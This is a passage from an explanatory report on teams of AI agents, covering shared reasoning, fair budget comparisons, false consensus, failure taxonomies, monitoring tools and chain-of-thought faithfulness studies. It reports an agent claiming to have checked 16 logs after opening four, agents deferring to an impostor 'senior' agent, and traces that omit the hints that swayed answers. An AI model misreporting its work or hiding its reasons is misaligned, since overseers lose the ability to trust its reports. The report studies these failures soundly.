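Another possibility is that the agents divide the work. Each agent might read a third of the documents, which leaves it more room in its context to think about them. The agents might also reuse each other's discoveries, so that when one finds a useful source or hits a dead end, the other two don't have to repeat the search. Sharing reasoning matters more for this reuse than for dividing the work, which mainly requires agents to share assignments and results.

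A fair test therefore has to give the single agent as much computation as the whole team, for example by letting it work three times as long or answer three times and take a vote. Measuring the value of communication also requires a team of the same size whose members don't communicate.

### A shared record of dead ends

In *AgentFugue*, Hu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested the reuse of reasoning by giving several agents the same question, without roles or an orchestrator, and connecting them through a "reasoning hub".

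Each agent searches alone until its context reaches 64,000 tokens. A small language model in the hub then condenses that work into a note on what the agent established, what it tried and which leads it ruled out. The note replaces the raw text in the agent's context, and the hub keeps the original. If a teammate's note looks promising, an agent can request specific information from the original, and the hub model reads the full text and writes a reply to that request. Hu and colleagues trained the hub model to write notes and replies that led to correct answers through shorter searches. They did not change the agents themselves.

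One question was about the founding year of a 19th-century shop in Shanghai. An agent had ruled out several department stores and recorded why, noting for instance that Wing On was founded too late, in 1907. It added that it had not yet identified the shop, but that looking for a dealer in foreign cloth seemed promising. A second agent read these notes, searched for cloth shops and found the correct answer, Dafeng, founded in 1853. The first agent never found Dafeng and answered 1885.

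Hu and colleagues compared pairs of agents on three benchmarks. BrowseComp needs long chains of web searches, WideSearch needs many separate facts, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert questions in many subjects. Both rival systems used a planner that handed out work and collected reports. The table gives scores in the order Qwen3.5-35B / DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

| System | BrowseComp | WideSearch | Humanity's Last Exam |
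|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 36.0 / 56.2 | 65.6 / 69.7 | 34.0 / 42.0 |
| Planner with two parallel searchers | 44.5 / 59.0 | 68.9 / 69.3 | 32.2 / 43.5 |
| Planner that creates its own specialists | 45.2 / 56.2 | 70.4 / 72.7 | 31.5 / 44.0 |
| Two peers with the hub | 50.0 / 71.2 | 72.3 / 74.2 | 41.0 / 49.5 |

The hub came first everywhere, but the table has no row for two peers without it, so it can't show that sharing was the reason. If two independent DeepSeek agents each had a 56.2% chance on every BrowseComp question, at least one would be right 81% of the time. The real ceiling is lower, since agents fail some questions on every attempt, but two attempts without sharing, plus a good way of choosing between them, could in principle account for the 71.2%. The budgets also differed, with 150 steps for each peer, or 300 for the pair, while the rival systems had 100 for each searcher and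 50 for the planner, or 250 in total.

A different experiment in the same paper is more persuasive. When Hu and colleagues increased the team from one Qwen agent to eight, the average accuracy of the individual agents rose until the team had about five members, while each agent made fewer searches and opened fewer pages. Extra attempts alone can't raise the average quality of an attempt, so the agents must have gained something useful from each other. This still doesn't show that five agents with a hub do better than one agent with five times the budget.

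Mixed teams also gained. When Qwen worked with three other models, the weaker models improved by more than ten points and the strongest, Kimi-K2.5, by a few. The agents also consulted the hub several times as often as in teams of identical models, presumably because notes from a different model told them more that they didn't already know. This fits the evidence from latent methods, where sharing helped mainly when the agents had different information.

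More sharing was not always better. In their only ablation, Hu and colleagues varied the hub's context budget, which controls how much evidence it can carry. Qwen pairs scored 47.5% on BrowseComp with a budget of 16,000 tokens, 58.0% with 32,000, 50.0% with the 64,000 used in the main tests, and 36.0% with 128,000, which was no better than one agent. Hu and colleagues call their main results conservative because the main tests did not use the best-scoring budget, but choosing that budget after seeing the test scores would overstate the system's performance. They did not test the hub without its training, or notes without the option of reopening the originals.

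The notes can also mislead. Another question asked for a historic building that met eight conditions, including a city population of 100,000 to 125,000. The notes recorded that a prison farm in Sugar Land, Texas, failed this condition because the city had only about 87,000 people, and that it "likely does not fit". But they also described it as the only confirmed match for a clue about someone's father, and an agent eventually gave it as the answer with 65% confidence. The correct answer was Fort Henry. Hu and colleagues suggest labelling such candidates as ruled out and blocking them from the final answer, which seems more reliable than hoping the next agent reads the note carefully.

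### The same budget for one agent and for a team

The broadest attempt at a fair comparison comes from Google and MIT. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with the same tools and prompts throughout. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, usually of three agents:

- independent agents that never communicate, whose outputs a program joins together
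- peers that debate over three rounds
- workers under an orchestrator
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct messages between workers

This made 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The table shows average success rates, in per cent, for five of the six benchmarks.

| Task | One agent | Independent | Peers | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 61 | 63 |
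| Office tasks with 16 tools | 63 | 56 | 66 | 62 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| Repairing software | 52 | 44 | 49 | 51 |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 33 | 28 |

On the sixth benchmark, which consists of command-line tasks, a single agent scored 34%, independent agents 35% and a team with an orchestrator 28%. The two programming benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, so small differences in their scores mean little. Overall, using a team lowered scores by an average of 0.3%.

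The records of individual runs explain the extremes. To craft a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite into place and crafts the item. An orchestrator split this among three agents, giving one the recipe, another the inventory (which every agent could already see) and the third the crafting. The team spent its budget discussing a three-step task. In financial analysis, by contrast, one agent could read news and regulation while another went through company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent doing all of this in order ran out of steps before it had looked widely enough.

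Peers that talked beat independent agents on all five tasks in the table, by 5 to 16 points. But the program joined the independent agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, which is an unusually weak way to combine work. Some of the peers' advantage may come simply from having a way to settle on one answer.

The budgets may not have been as equal as Kim and colleagues intended. They report that every arrangement averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but also that single agents had 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens and peers had 23.9. The two succeeded about equally often overall, so these rates would be almost the same if both had used the same number of tokens. Perhaps the limit covered each agent's reasoning but not the messages. If so, the teams lost at Minecraft despite using more computation, which strengthens that result, but the extra computation may explain part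 of their gain in financial analysis.

### When one agent is already good enough

Kim and colleagues' most robust finding is that using a team stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. A team can only improve on the tasks that one agent fails, but coordinating takes extra work on every task. This is a tendency with exceptions, such as the peers' small gain on office tasks, but newer models fit it. In web research, GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36% to 50%.

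If this holds, the tasks worth giving to a team will keep getting harder, because each new model can do more by itself. The strongest models in the main study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are all more than a year old. Some of the tasks they needed help with may no longer justify a team, though the threshold will probably stay accurate for longer than the list of tasks.

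Kim and colleagues also built a formula to predict which arrangement suits a task. It correctly predicted the best one for 87% of the combinations they had held back. When they tried it on GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3.0 models, it predicted the hybrid would do best for all three, but the peer and orchestrator arrangements did at least as well every time. A developer would be wiser to run a small trial than to rely on the formula.

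Bigger teams brought diminishing returns. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then fell. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and the fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for ten agents and 7 for one. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar turning point in token use for teams that build web applications. Token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents and rose beyond that. A developer might still accept higher token use for a better application.

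### How errors grew

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times. This is the most alarming-sounding number in their study, but it needs careful interpretation because they measured errors in two ways.

The 17.2 is a "trace-level" factor, an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each run's record. The simpler "task-level" factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The last column below shows the task-level factor, calculated from the average success rates.

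| Arrangement | Success (%) | Turns per task | Trace-level factor | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0 | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Peers | 47.7 | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Orchestrator | 46.3 | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2 | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Independent agents failed about 18% more often than a single agent, not 17 times as often. Kim and colleagues put the task-level factor at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The trace-level factor of 17.2 reflects mistakes that went into the final answer because nobody checked them. It can't describe errors spreading between agents, since these agents exchanged no messages. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for their other measures, the trace-level factor had no significant effect of its own on success.

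The ranking still makes sense because an orchestrator reads each worker's output before using it, and peers challenge each other, so both catch some mistakes. The rate at which agents overlooked information they had already established was 8.3% with an orchestrator, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents. Teams also make mistakes that a single agent can't, such as misreading a message or doing the same job twice. The rate of these mistakes was 1.8% with an orchestrator and 12.4% in the hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules for who talks to whom.

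### What communication can achieve in principle

In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) prove what teams of agents could do at best, whereas experimental results depend on the models and prompts used. They divide an input of length N equally among w agents, each an idealised transformer, the design behind current language models. They then count the total computation, the longest chain of steps (which represents time) and the number of messages.

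The paper's first result is that a team can never reduce the total computation by more than a constant factor, because one agent could do the same work by taking each member's part in turn. A team's remaining advantages are speed and the ability to handle an input too long for one agent. The gain in speed depends on the kind of problem. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Problem | Total computation | Time | Messages |
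|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one fact | w | constant | constant |
| Tracking a changing state | N | N/w + log w | w |
| Following a chain of k facts | at most w × k | k | k |

Agents can easily divide the work of finding one fact in a text. Each agent checks its own part, and the one that finds the answer reports it.

Tracking a state means applying a long series of changes, such as the moves in a chess game. The simplest case is deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. With 1,024 bits and 32 agents, each agent works through 32 bits, and the agents then combine their answers in pairs over five rounds. That takes roughly 37 steps instead of 1,024. This speed-up requires more communication, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that no team can get it with a fixed number of messages.

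When a question depends on a chain of facts, adding more agents does not make answering it faster in the worst case. To answer "Who is the boss of the friend of George?", an agent has to identify the friend before any agent can look for the boss. If different agents hold the two facts, one has to wait for the other.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also compare communication with voting when agents have only about log N steps to solve the odd-or-even problem. If each agent reads the whole string and they vote, the number of agents needed grows exponentially with a power of N, which soon becomes impractical. If they combine partial answers, N agents are enough. In tests with two Llama models, combining partial answers also beat voting, and its lead grew as the strings got longer. On chains of facts, communication usually won, but voting sometimes did better on the shortest chains, probably because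 each round of messages adds another chance for a mistake.

In these protocols the agents share very little reasoning. An agent that has counted its ones needs to send only "odd" or "even". When the method is known in advance and each partial answer is reliable, a short result is enough.

### Thousands of agents on one problem

The largest teams of 2026 worked on mathematics. Anthropic's first formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on Prove2Me, a platform that organises a proof as a tree of statements and tracks which ones depend on which. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory whose researchers helped build the platform, the agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean, more than five times as much as Lean's main library contains.

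An agent that needed one of those theorems could use it without knowing how another agent had proved it, because Lean had already checked the proof. The agents reused each other's work on a huge scale, but they mostly reused results rather than reasoning. The 1,000 agents in the later run that Martin describes also exchanged notes, but that run differed from the first in too many ways to show whether the notes helped.

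OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that in September its agents found the first proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down so that a fluid's speed grows without limit. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once, and the proof came 88 hours after the first agents started.

Agents could message others in their own group. OpenAI told some groups to look for a proof that fluids always stay smooth and others to look for a breakdown. A team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, and OpenAI gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Later it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed them on in new prompts. The group that found the proof had received such guidance.

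The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. They seem to have worked mostly alone, which may be how such a large team avoided the rising coordination overhead that Kim and colleagues measured in small teams.

The shared insights may well have been essential to the proof, but they are not the only possible explanation. OpenAI also moved agents over from other problems and switched to a better version of the model during the run, and that model was already well ahead of anything it had released. OpenAI describes no second attempt in which the groups worked separately. A proper comparison would be expensive, since OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Repeating the smaller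 problem several times, with and without messages between the agents, would be cheaper.

In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents worked on one codebase for nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, and produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. Google (2026) reports that teams of agents that criticise and revise each other's work solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science. These projects show that teams can finish very large jobs, but they don't show how well one agent with the same model and budget would have done.

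### Which tasks gain

Teams are most worth trying when one agent usually fails and the work splits into parts that agents can do separately. Financial research is one example, and searching for a proof with many possible approaches is another. It also helps a lot if something reliable can check the results, as Lean does for proofs and tests do for software, because the team can then find a good attempt even if nearly all the others fail. A single agent is better for a short task with a fixed order of steps, or for anything one agent already does well.

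Sharing reasoning seems to help in fewer cases than sharing results. It is most useful in open-ended searches where dead ends take a lot of work to explore, because a record of why they failed saves other agents from repeating them. Agents can use a proved theorem or a correct subtotal without knowing how it was reached.

All these comparisons assume that one agent could have done the whole job. A single agent couldn't replace the flight, hotel and car agents, because their companies won't give it all their records. These agents have to communicate whether or not a team is more efficient, so the practical question is how much they should share. An experiment could test this by giving the same agents the same budget in three conditions: staying silent, sharing only results, and sharing both results and reasons. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues ran that experiment.

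## Why do teams of agents agree on wrong answers?

When several agents give the same answer, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right if they could all have made the same mistake. Agents that share a model, a source or each other's arguments often make the same mistake, and the result is false consensus, which means agreement on a wrong answer.

### What five votes are worth

Suppose five agents each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right and decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them are right is

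10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

If five agents that are each right 70% of the time all make the same errors, the majority is also right only 70% of the time, so the four extra agents add nothing. The effect on unanimous answers is larger. All five agents would be wrong on three questions in ten, compared with about one in 400 if their errors were independent.

Voting can also fail when the agents never influence each other. Suppose half the questions are easy and each agent gets 95% of them right, while the other half are hard and each agent gets 45% of them right. The average is still 70%. Voting raises the score on the easy questions to almost 100% but lowers it on the hard ones to 41%, because each agent is more likely to be wrong than right on a hard question.

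| Five agents, each right 70% of the time | Majority is right | All five are wrong | A unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 84% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Half the questions easy, half hard | 70% | 2.5% | 94% |
| Identical errors | 70% | 30% | 70% |

When a question has more than two possible answers, agents that make mistakes independently will often pick different wrong ones, so agreement is better evidence that an answer is right than the table suggests.

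### How agents lose their independence

In the holiday example, suppose five agents have to decide whether the rental desk will still be open when the customer lands at 23:40. The company's current web page lists a closing time of 22:00, but an old page still online lists midnight. The first agent finds the old page and writes that the pick-up will work. The other four read this message before they search, accept the midnight closing time and agree. The vote is five to nothing, but it rests on one agent's reading of the wrong page. If each agent had searched before reading anyone else's message, one of them might have found the current page.

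Sharing reasoning could help, because another agent could find the page in a full trace and open it. But *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) found that when agents debated two sets of medical questions, the detectable contradictions between them decreased while their reasoning became less similar. Someone who saw only the final agreement would probably assume their reasoning had become more similar.

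Agents can also be swayed by a majority or by a colleague's apparent seniority. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and Wang, 2025) describes a news-checking team in which seven agents found a viral story on well-known sites and three traced it to a retracted paper. The agent that weighed their findings declared the story true. In a medical scenario, one agent posed as a senior clinician and recommended a plan that differed from the guidelines. The final output followed the "senior" agent in all ten runs. These are staged cases, so they show that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

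Sometimes a model notices a problem but goes along with its teammates anyway. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested current models in situations such as a hospital case where teammates back an unsafe request. Across its tests, 62% of the frontier models' failures came after the model had noticed the problem. Making models better at spotting errors would do little to prevent those failures.

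Copies of one model can fail together even if they never communicate, because they tend to misread the same page in the same way. Gradient Institute calls this "monoculture collapse". *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured how often three "readers" of a teammate's behaviour were all wrong, in tests that included people as well as language models. Switching from the less accurate readers to the more accurate ones made these joint failures only 1.6 to 3.8 times rarer. If the readers' errors had been independent, the switch should have made them 2.7 to 46 times rarer.

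The benefit of using different models is less clear. Thomson Reuters cites a 2026 paper, *Consensus is Not Verification*, which found that errors are highly correlated both within and across model families. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, offers a less worrying explanation for such correlations. On 27,842 test items, the median agreement score between models was 0.498, but it fell to roughly zero (−0.018) after Zinner adjusted for each item's difficulty. Most shared failures therefore seem to come from hard questions rather than a hidden flaw that all the models share.

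This is reassuring about the models, but it doesn't mean that voting helps. The table's middle row shows the case Zinner found, where errors are independent once difficulty is taken into account, and there a majority does no better than one agent. Zinner also found that the models that failed together were almost never grouped by developer, so a company can't assume that each vendor it uses adds an independent opinion.

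### What the Berkeley taxonomy counts

The best-known attempt to classify the failures of agent teams is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which a Berkeley group presented in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). The group collected records of complete runs from popular systems for building agent teams. Experts read the records, described what went wrong and revised the definitions until agreement among three annotators reached 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled more runs. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that the final collection has more than 1,600 records from seven systems, and that the model was 94% accurate when compared with the experts.

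MAST has 14 kinds of failure in three categories:

- specification and system design, such as repeating a finished step or not recognising when to stop
- misalignment between agents, such as withholding information or ignoring what another agent said
- verification and termination, such as stopping early or not checking the result

The April 2025 version attributes 37% of failures to misalignment between agents in one chart and 31% in another, or about a third. VentureBeat describes these as failures from "misaligned goals", which is too narrow. The category also includes cases where an agent acts against its own reasoning, which can happen without teammates. That mistake accounts for 13.2% of all failures in Meiklejohn's summary, leaving roughly a fifth for problems between agents.

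The systems in the study failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, but they ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, so these rates are out of date. MAST's categories have held up better, though they mostly describe symptoms. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applied MAST's labels to newer records and traced 95 failed runs back to where the error began. The symptom appeared a median of five recorded hops after the origin. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and then one of them acted on it. A developer who repairs the step with the MAST label may therefore leave the original error in place.

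MAST also has no label for agreeing too soon, which is the failure that matters most here.

### Where debates go wrong

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran debates on 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, programming and other fields, and almost half ended with a wrong answer. They classified the errors in 3,211 failed debates that lasted more than one round. In 83.4% of these, the group made an error in reaching its decision, such as settling on an answer too early, and in 94.9% it failed to recover from an earlier mistake.

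These percentages mean little without a comparison, so the researchers also labelled 500 debates that ended in correct answers, with the outcome hidden from the labeller.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misused tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Wrong framing that persists | 8% | 60% |

Individual mistakes were equally common in successful and failed debates, and 91.2% of the successful debates contained at least one error. The failed debates differed mainly in that no agent corrected the mistakes. The turning point was often the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers. Reasoning errors then became less common and consensus errors more common.

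Part of this contrast may come from how the agreement was labelled. A labeller that can solve the question can tell when the agents' answer is wrong, even without seeing the outcome, and so may call their quick agreement premature rather than efficient. The models were also open-weight, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS 120B, and well behind today's best. Still, the gaps are so large that the basic pattern is probably real.

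### Outshift's figures

Outshift published similar but more dramatic findings in late 2026. The accounts disagree about which experiment produced which number.

| Finding | What Outshift studied |
|---|---|
| Every session had at least one "cognitive failure" | 68 public sessions of agents writing software, according to Kleinman |
| Accuracy was 98% with one failure, 81% with two and 16% with three | ChatDev, a team of coding agents, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026); Kleinman links falling accuracy to an experiment with five agents |
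| 75% of debates ended with every agent agreeing on a wrong answer | Staged debates between five agents, according to VentureBeat |

For the accuracy figures, Kleinman's account seems slightly more plausible, because debate questions, unlike software, usually have one right answer. But the two accounts can't both be right if they describe the same result.

Sources also define failure differently. VentureBeat counts any case where agents fail to align on a goal, coordinate, negotiate tradeoffs or check the result. Newsroom America describes cases where agents misread each other, verified nothing and reached a false consensus. A session could easily meet only the first definition.

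Nearly all of this comes from paid content. Outshift sponsored the VentureBeat and Axios articles, and Newsroom America summarised a piece from MIT Technology Review's custom content arm, not its editorial staff. SuperDataScience, drawing on an interview with Pandey, reports that Outshift also found a failure in every session it analysed from its own deployments.

Every session had a failure, but teams with only one were still right 98% of the time, and Pitre and colleagues found errors in most successful debates too. Accuracy fell to 16% with a third failure, but this doesn't show that the third failure caused the wrong answers, since harder tasks would produce both more failures and more wrong answers.

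If the five agents had answered independently, each would have had to be wrong at least 94% of the time to produce the 75% figure (0.944⁵ ≈ 0.75). So either the questions were very hard or misleading, or the discussion pulled the agents toward the same answer. VentureBeat reports that the agents backed off their positions, which suggests the discussion was responsible. Measuring the damage would require knowing how many agents had the right answer before the discussion started.

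### How SCOPE and MAS-Lab look for failures

Outshift's remedy starts with SCOPE, the "System for Cognitive Observability, Provenance & Explainability". It reads records that companies already collect through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logging what software does, which might show that the flight agent called a fare search and got a reply in 1.2 seconds. Ordinary monitoring checks for errors, delays and high costs, while SCOPE checks what the agents said and did for signs that they had drifted from their shared goal.

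This can work only if the records contain enough detail. AGNTCY's *Observe SDK* extends OpenTelemetry with measures for agent teams, such as how accurately agents delegate tasks. Developers add it by marking important functions in their code. A company that has logged only timings and error codes would probably have to do some of this work first.

Such a tool is needed. *MAESTRO* (2026), which is independent of Outshift, found that 75.17% of failures in the agent systems it tested were silent, meaning the system returned a plausible but unusable response without raising an error. Newsroom America reports Outshift's example of a trip planner that scored 66% for health on ordinary monitoring tools. SCOPE detected four cognitive failures in the same application and scored its completion at 0%. However, the two scores measure different things, and 66% was already low enough to cause concern.

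Labelling conversations automatically is also difficult. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined an experiment in which three agents planned a trip and some had false information in their instructions. The automatic judge penalised agents for mentioning a false detail even when they were reporting it as a teammate's mistake. A monitoring tool with this flaw would lower a team's score for pointing out each other's mistakes, which is the behaviour that prevents false consensus.

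Pitre and colleagues built a simpler monitor that ignores the agents' messages and tracks only how their answers and confidence change between rounds. They report that it catches nearly all of its target errors before the agents give a final answer. That catch rate alone doesn't show that the monitor is useful, because one that flagged every debate would catch every error.

Before an owner relies on a team of agents, MAS-Lab runs a workflow repeatedly and checks whether the outcome matches what the owner specified. Outshift found that rewording a request could trigger failures even when the facts stayed the same, so repetition is useful. But if the owner specifies "100,000 users" without saying which kind, a team that builds for the wrong kind could still pass.

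### Which remedies work

The measured remedies with the clearest benefits bring in something from outside the discussion.

| Change | Measured effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Letting agents look up evidence | Failures on two sets of factual questions fell from 74.6% to 36.4% | Pitre and colleagues |
| Checking the result against the overall goal | ChatDev's results improved by 15.6% | Meiklejohn |
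| Seven agents instead of three | No significant reduction in failures | Pitre and colleagues |
| Giving agents explicit roles | No detectable effect | Pitre and colleagues |
| Adding a hierarchy | Less switching between answers, but no fewer failures | Pitre and colleagues |

The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors, but they also suppressed correct minority answers more often, which cancelled out much of the benefit.

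Having agents answer before they discuss is easy to implement, since a program only has to store each answer before showing it to the others. There is no comparable figure for its effect, but the change Pitre and colleagues saw in the second round suggests it would be worth doing. Storing the first answers also makes the final vote easier to interpret. If the agents start divided three to two and end unanimous without finding any new evidence, the unanimous vote deserves no more confidence than the original split.

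The drawback is that agents sometimes can't answer without each other's information. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary of Anthropic's research, reports that when Anthropic split the key facts among several agents, even the best groups chose correctly only about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent with all the facts. A reasonable compromise is for agents to share their findings early but wait to share their conclusions. In the rental example, the first agent would send the page's address and date first, and its verdict later.

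Assigned dissent, where one agent is told to object, has less direct support. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's tests. 冷眸 reports that making agents more sceptical in those tests suppressed correct objections, while keeping them open made them easier to manipulate. A sceptical group presumably also distrusts the one member who is right. Telling only one agent to object might avoid this, and it could help models that notice a problem but don't act on it. However, an agent that must always object will often be wrong, and the others may start to ignore it.

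Mixing different models in a team seems worth trying but unreliable. Pitre and colleagues found that teams of identical models had more trouble recovering from errors, while mixed teams had more trouble communicating. Making copies of one model behave differently also has limits. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* swapped the labels for half the copies in each team to break a default they shared. In all 12 conditions, the teams still did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, though only three of the differences were statistically significant. Different models may be more useful for showing that an answer is uncertain than for deciding which answer is right. Thomson Reuters describes a product that runs several models and treats disagreement as a signal that the user should slow down.

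Outside checks also have limits. Looking things up helped so much partly because the questions required facts the models didn't have. A search that returns the old rental page would only strengthen the wrong answer, so the agents would do better to query the company's booking system. Someone also has to make sure the check happens. In one run described in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Claude Opus 5.5 opened four of 16 logs, reported on all 16 and cited one it had never opened. A simple program that withheld approval until the agent had opened every log would have caught this without a second agent's opinion.

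## Can one agent trust what another says about its reasons?

Suppose the car-rental agent offers to hold a car for Thursday night at $60 a day and recommends full insurance because thefts are common near the airport. Before the trip-planning agent acts on this message, it has to accept four claims, each of which needs a different kind of support.

| Claim | What can support it | What can still go wrong |
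|---|---|---|
| The rental company's agent sent the message | A digital signature | Someone may have stolen the key |
| The company lets this agent make the offer | A credential stating what the agent may do | The credential may allow more than the company intended |
| Thefts are common near the airport | Police figures or another independent source | The source may be out of date or wrong |
| The thefts are why the agent recommends insurance | Tests that change the facts and check whether the recommendation changes | Outsiders can rarely run them |

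Security engineers have good tools for checking identity and fairly good ones for authority. They have nothing comparable for truth or for reasons.

### What signatures and credentials settle

The rental agent's software signs a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. A2A already supports signed agent cards and logins, so identity is nearly a solved problem as long as companies protect their keys.

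Establishing an agent's authority takes more work. *Building a Security Framework for the Agentic Enterprise* (Cam-Winget, 2026) describes a Cisco design in which an agent proves its identity and then receives an access token, a digital pass that covers one resource and soon expires. The token identifies the agent and, where relevant, the person or organisation that delegated the task. The system checks each request against this information and logs the result.

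A token could show the trip agent that the rental agent is allowed to offer cars for as little as $60 a day, but not that the company wants this particular offer. For example, if the company meant to allow discounts only in winter but forgot to say so, a summer discount would still pass every check.

Mistakes with permissions seem to be common. In a Cisco survey that Cam-Winget cites, 24% of 1,380 IT and security leaders reported an incident in the previous year in which an AI agent or other "non-human identity" had compromised, excessive or unauthorised access. That category presumably includes ordinary automated accounts, so the figure doesn't show how many incidents involved agents. Cisco also sells security products, so it may have an interest in reporting a high figure.

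Neither tool does much to show whether a statement is true, because a signature is equally valid on a false one. An attacker who manipulates the rental agent through something it reads doesn't need the key, since the agent's own software will sign the altered message. The signature does make it harder for the company to deny later that its agent made the claim.

### Whether a trace names the real reason

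Researchers often test stated reasons by planting a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. If the model switches to that option, the hint counts as having influenced it.
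4. Another model reads the reasoning trace and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answers influenced by a hint whose reasoning traces acknowledge that hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have long since replaced both. Young found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

This doesn't necessarily mean that traces have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1, which Chen and colleagues had also tested, scored 74.8% in Young's version and 94.8% when Young judged the traces by a different method. Young's hints were also more explicit. We can therefore learn little from a single faithfulness rate unless we know how the researcher worded the hints and judged the traces.

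Comparisons within one study are more informative. The models acknowledged a hint 79.4% of the time when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 53.9% of the time when it was presented as a professor's opinion. Agents in a debate see something more like the professor's opinion, so their traces may be a poor record of why they changed their answers.

Young also searched for words related to the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. This gap matters because an agent's partner usually receives something like the final answer, without the trace. Young suggests that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint, but the prompt asked them only to select an option, so they had little reason to mention it. An agent might disclose more if its partner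 asked for its reasons.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue that a trace's failure to mention the hint doesn't by itself prove the trace is unfaithful. They recommend also running tests that alter the trace to see what effect it has.

The source of an influence also affects whether the trace records it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, asked 15 open-weight models for their views on questions such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. They included evidence of the user's views, either in the user's message or in data returned by a tool. When the answer matched those views, every model's trace was less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer if the evidence came from a tool rather than the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage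 points.

The study didn't test messages between agents, but these also reach a model as outside material rather than as the user's words, so a similar gap seems likely. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, but this didn't reliably reduce the gap, which narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the traces became less open about the user's messages.

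Outsiders know less about the leading closed models, whose developers usually withhold the raw traces. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some, but they measure faithfulness and present the results differently.

### Explanations that help with prediction

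An agent's account of what caused its choice, even if incomplete, may help another agent predict what the first will do if circumstances change. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

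(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

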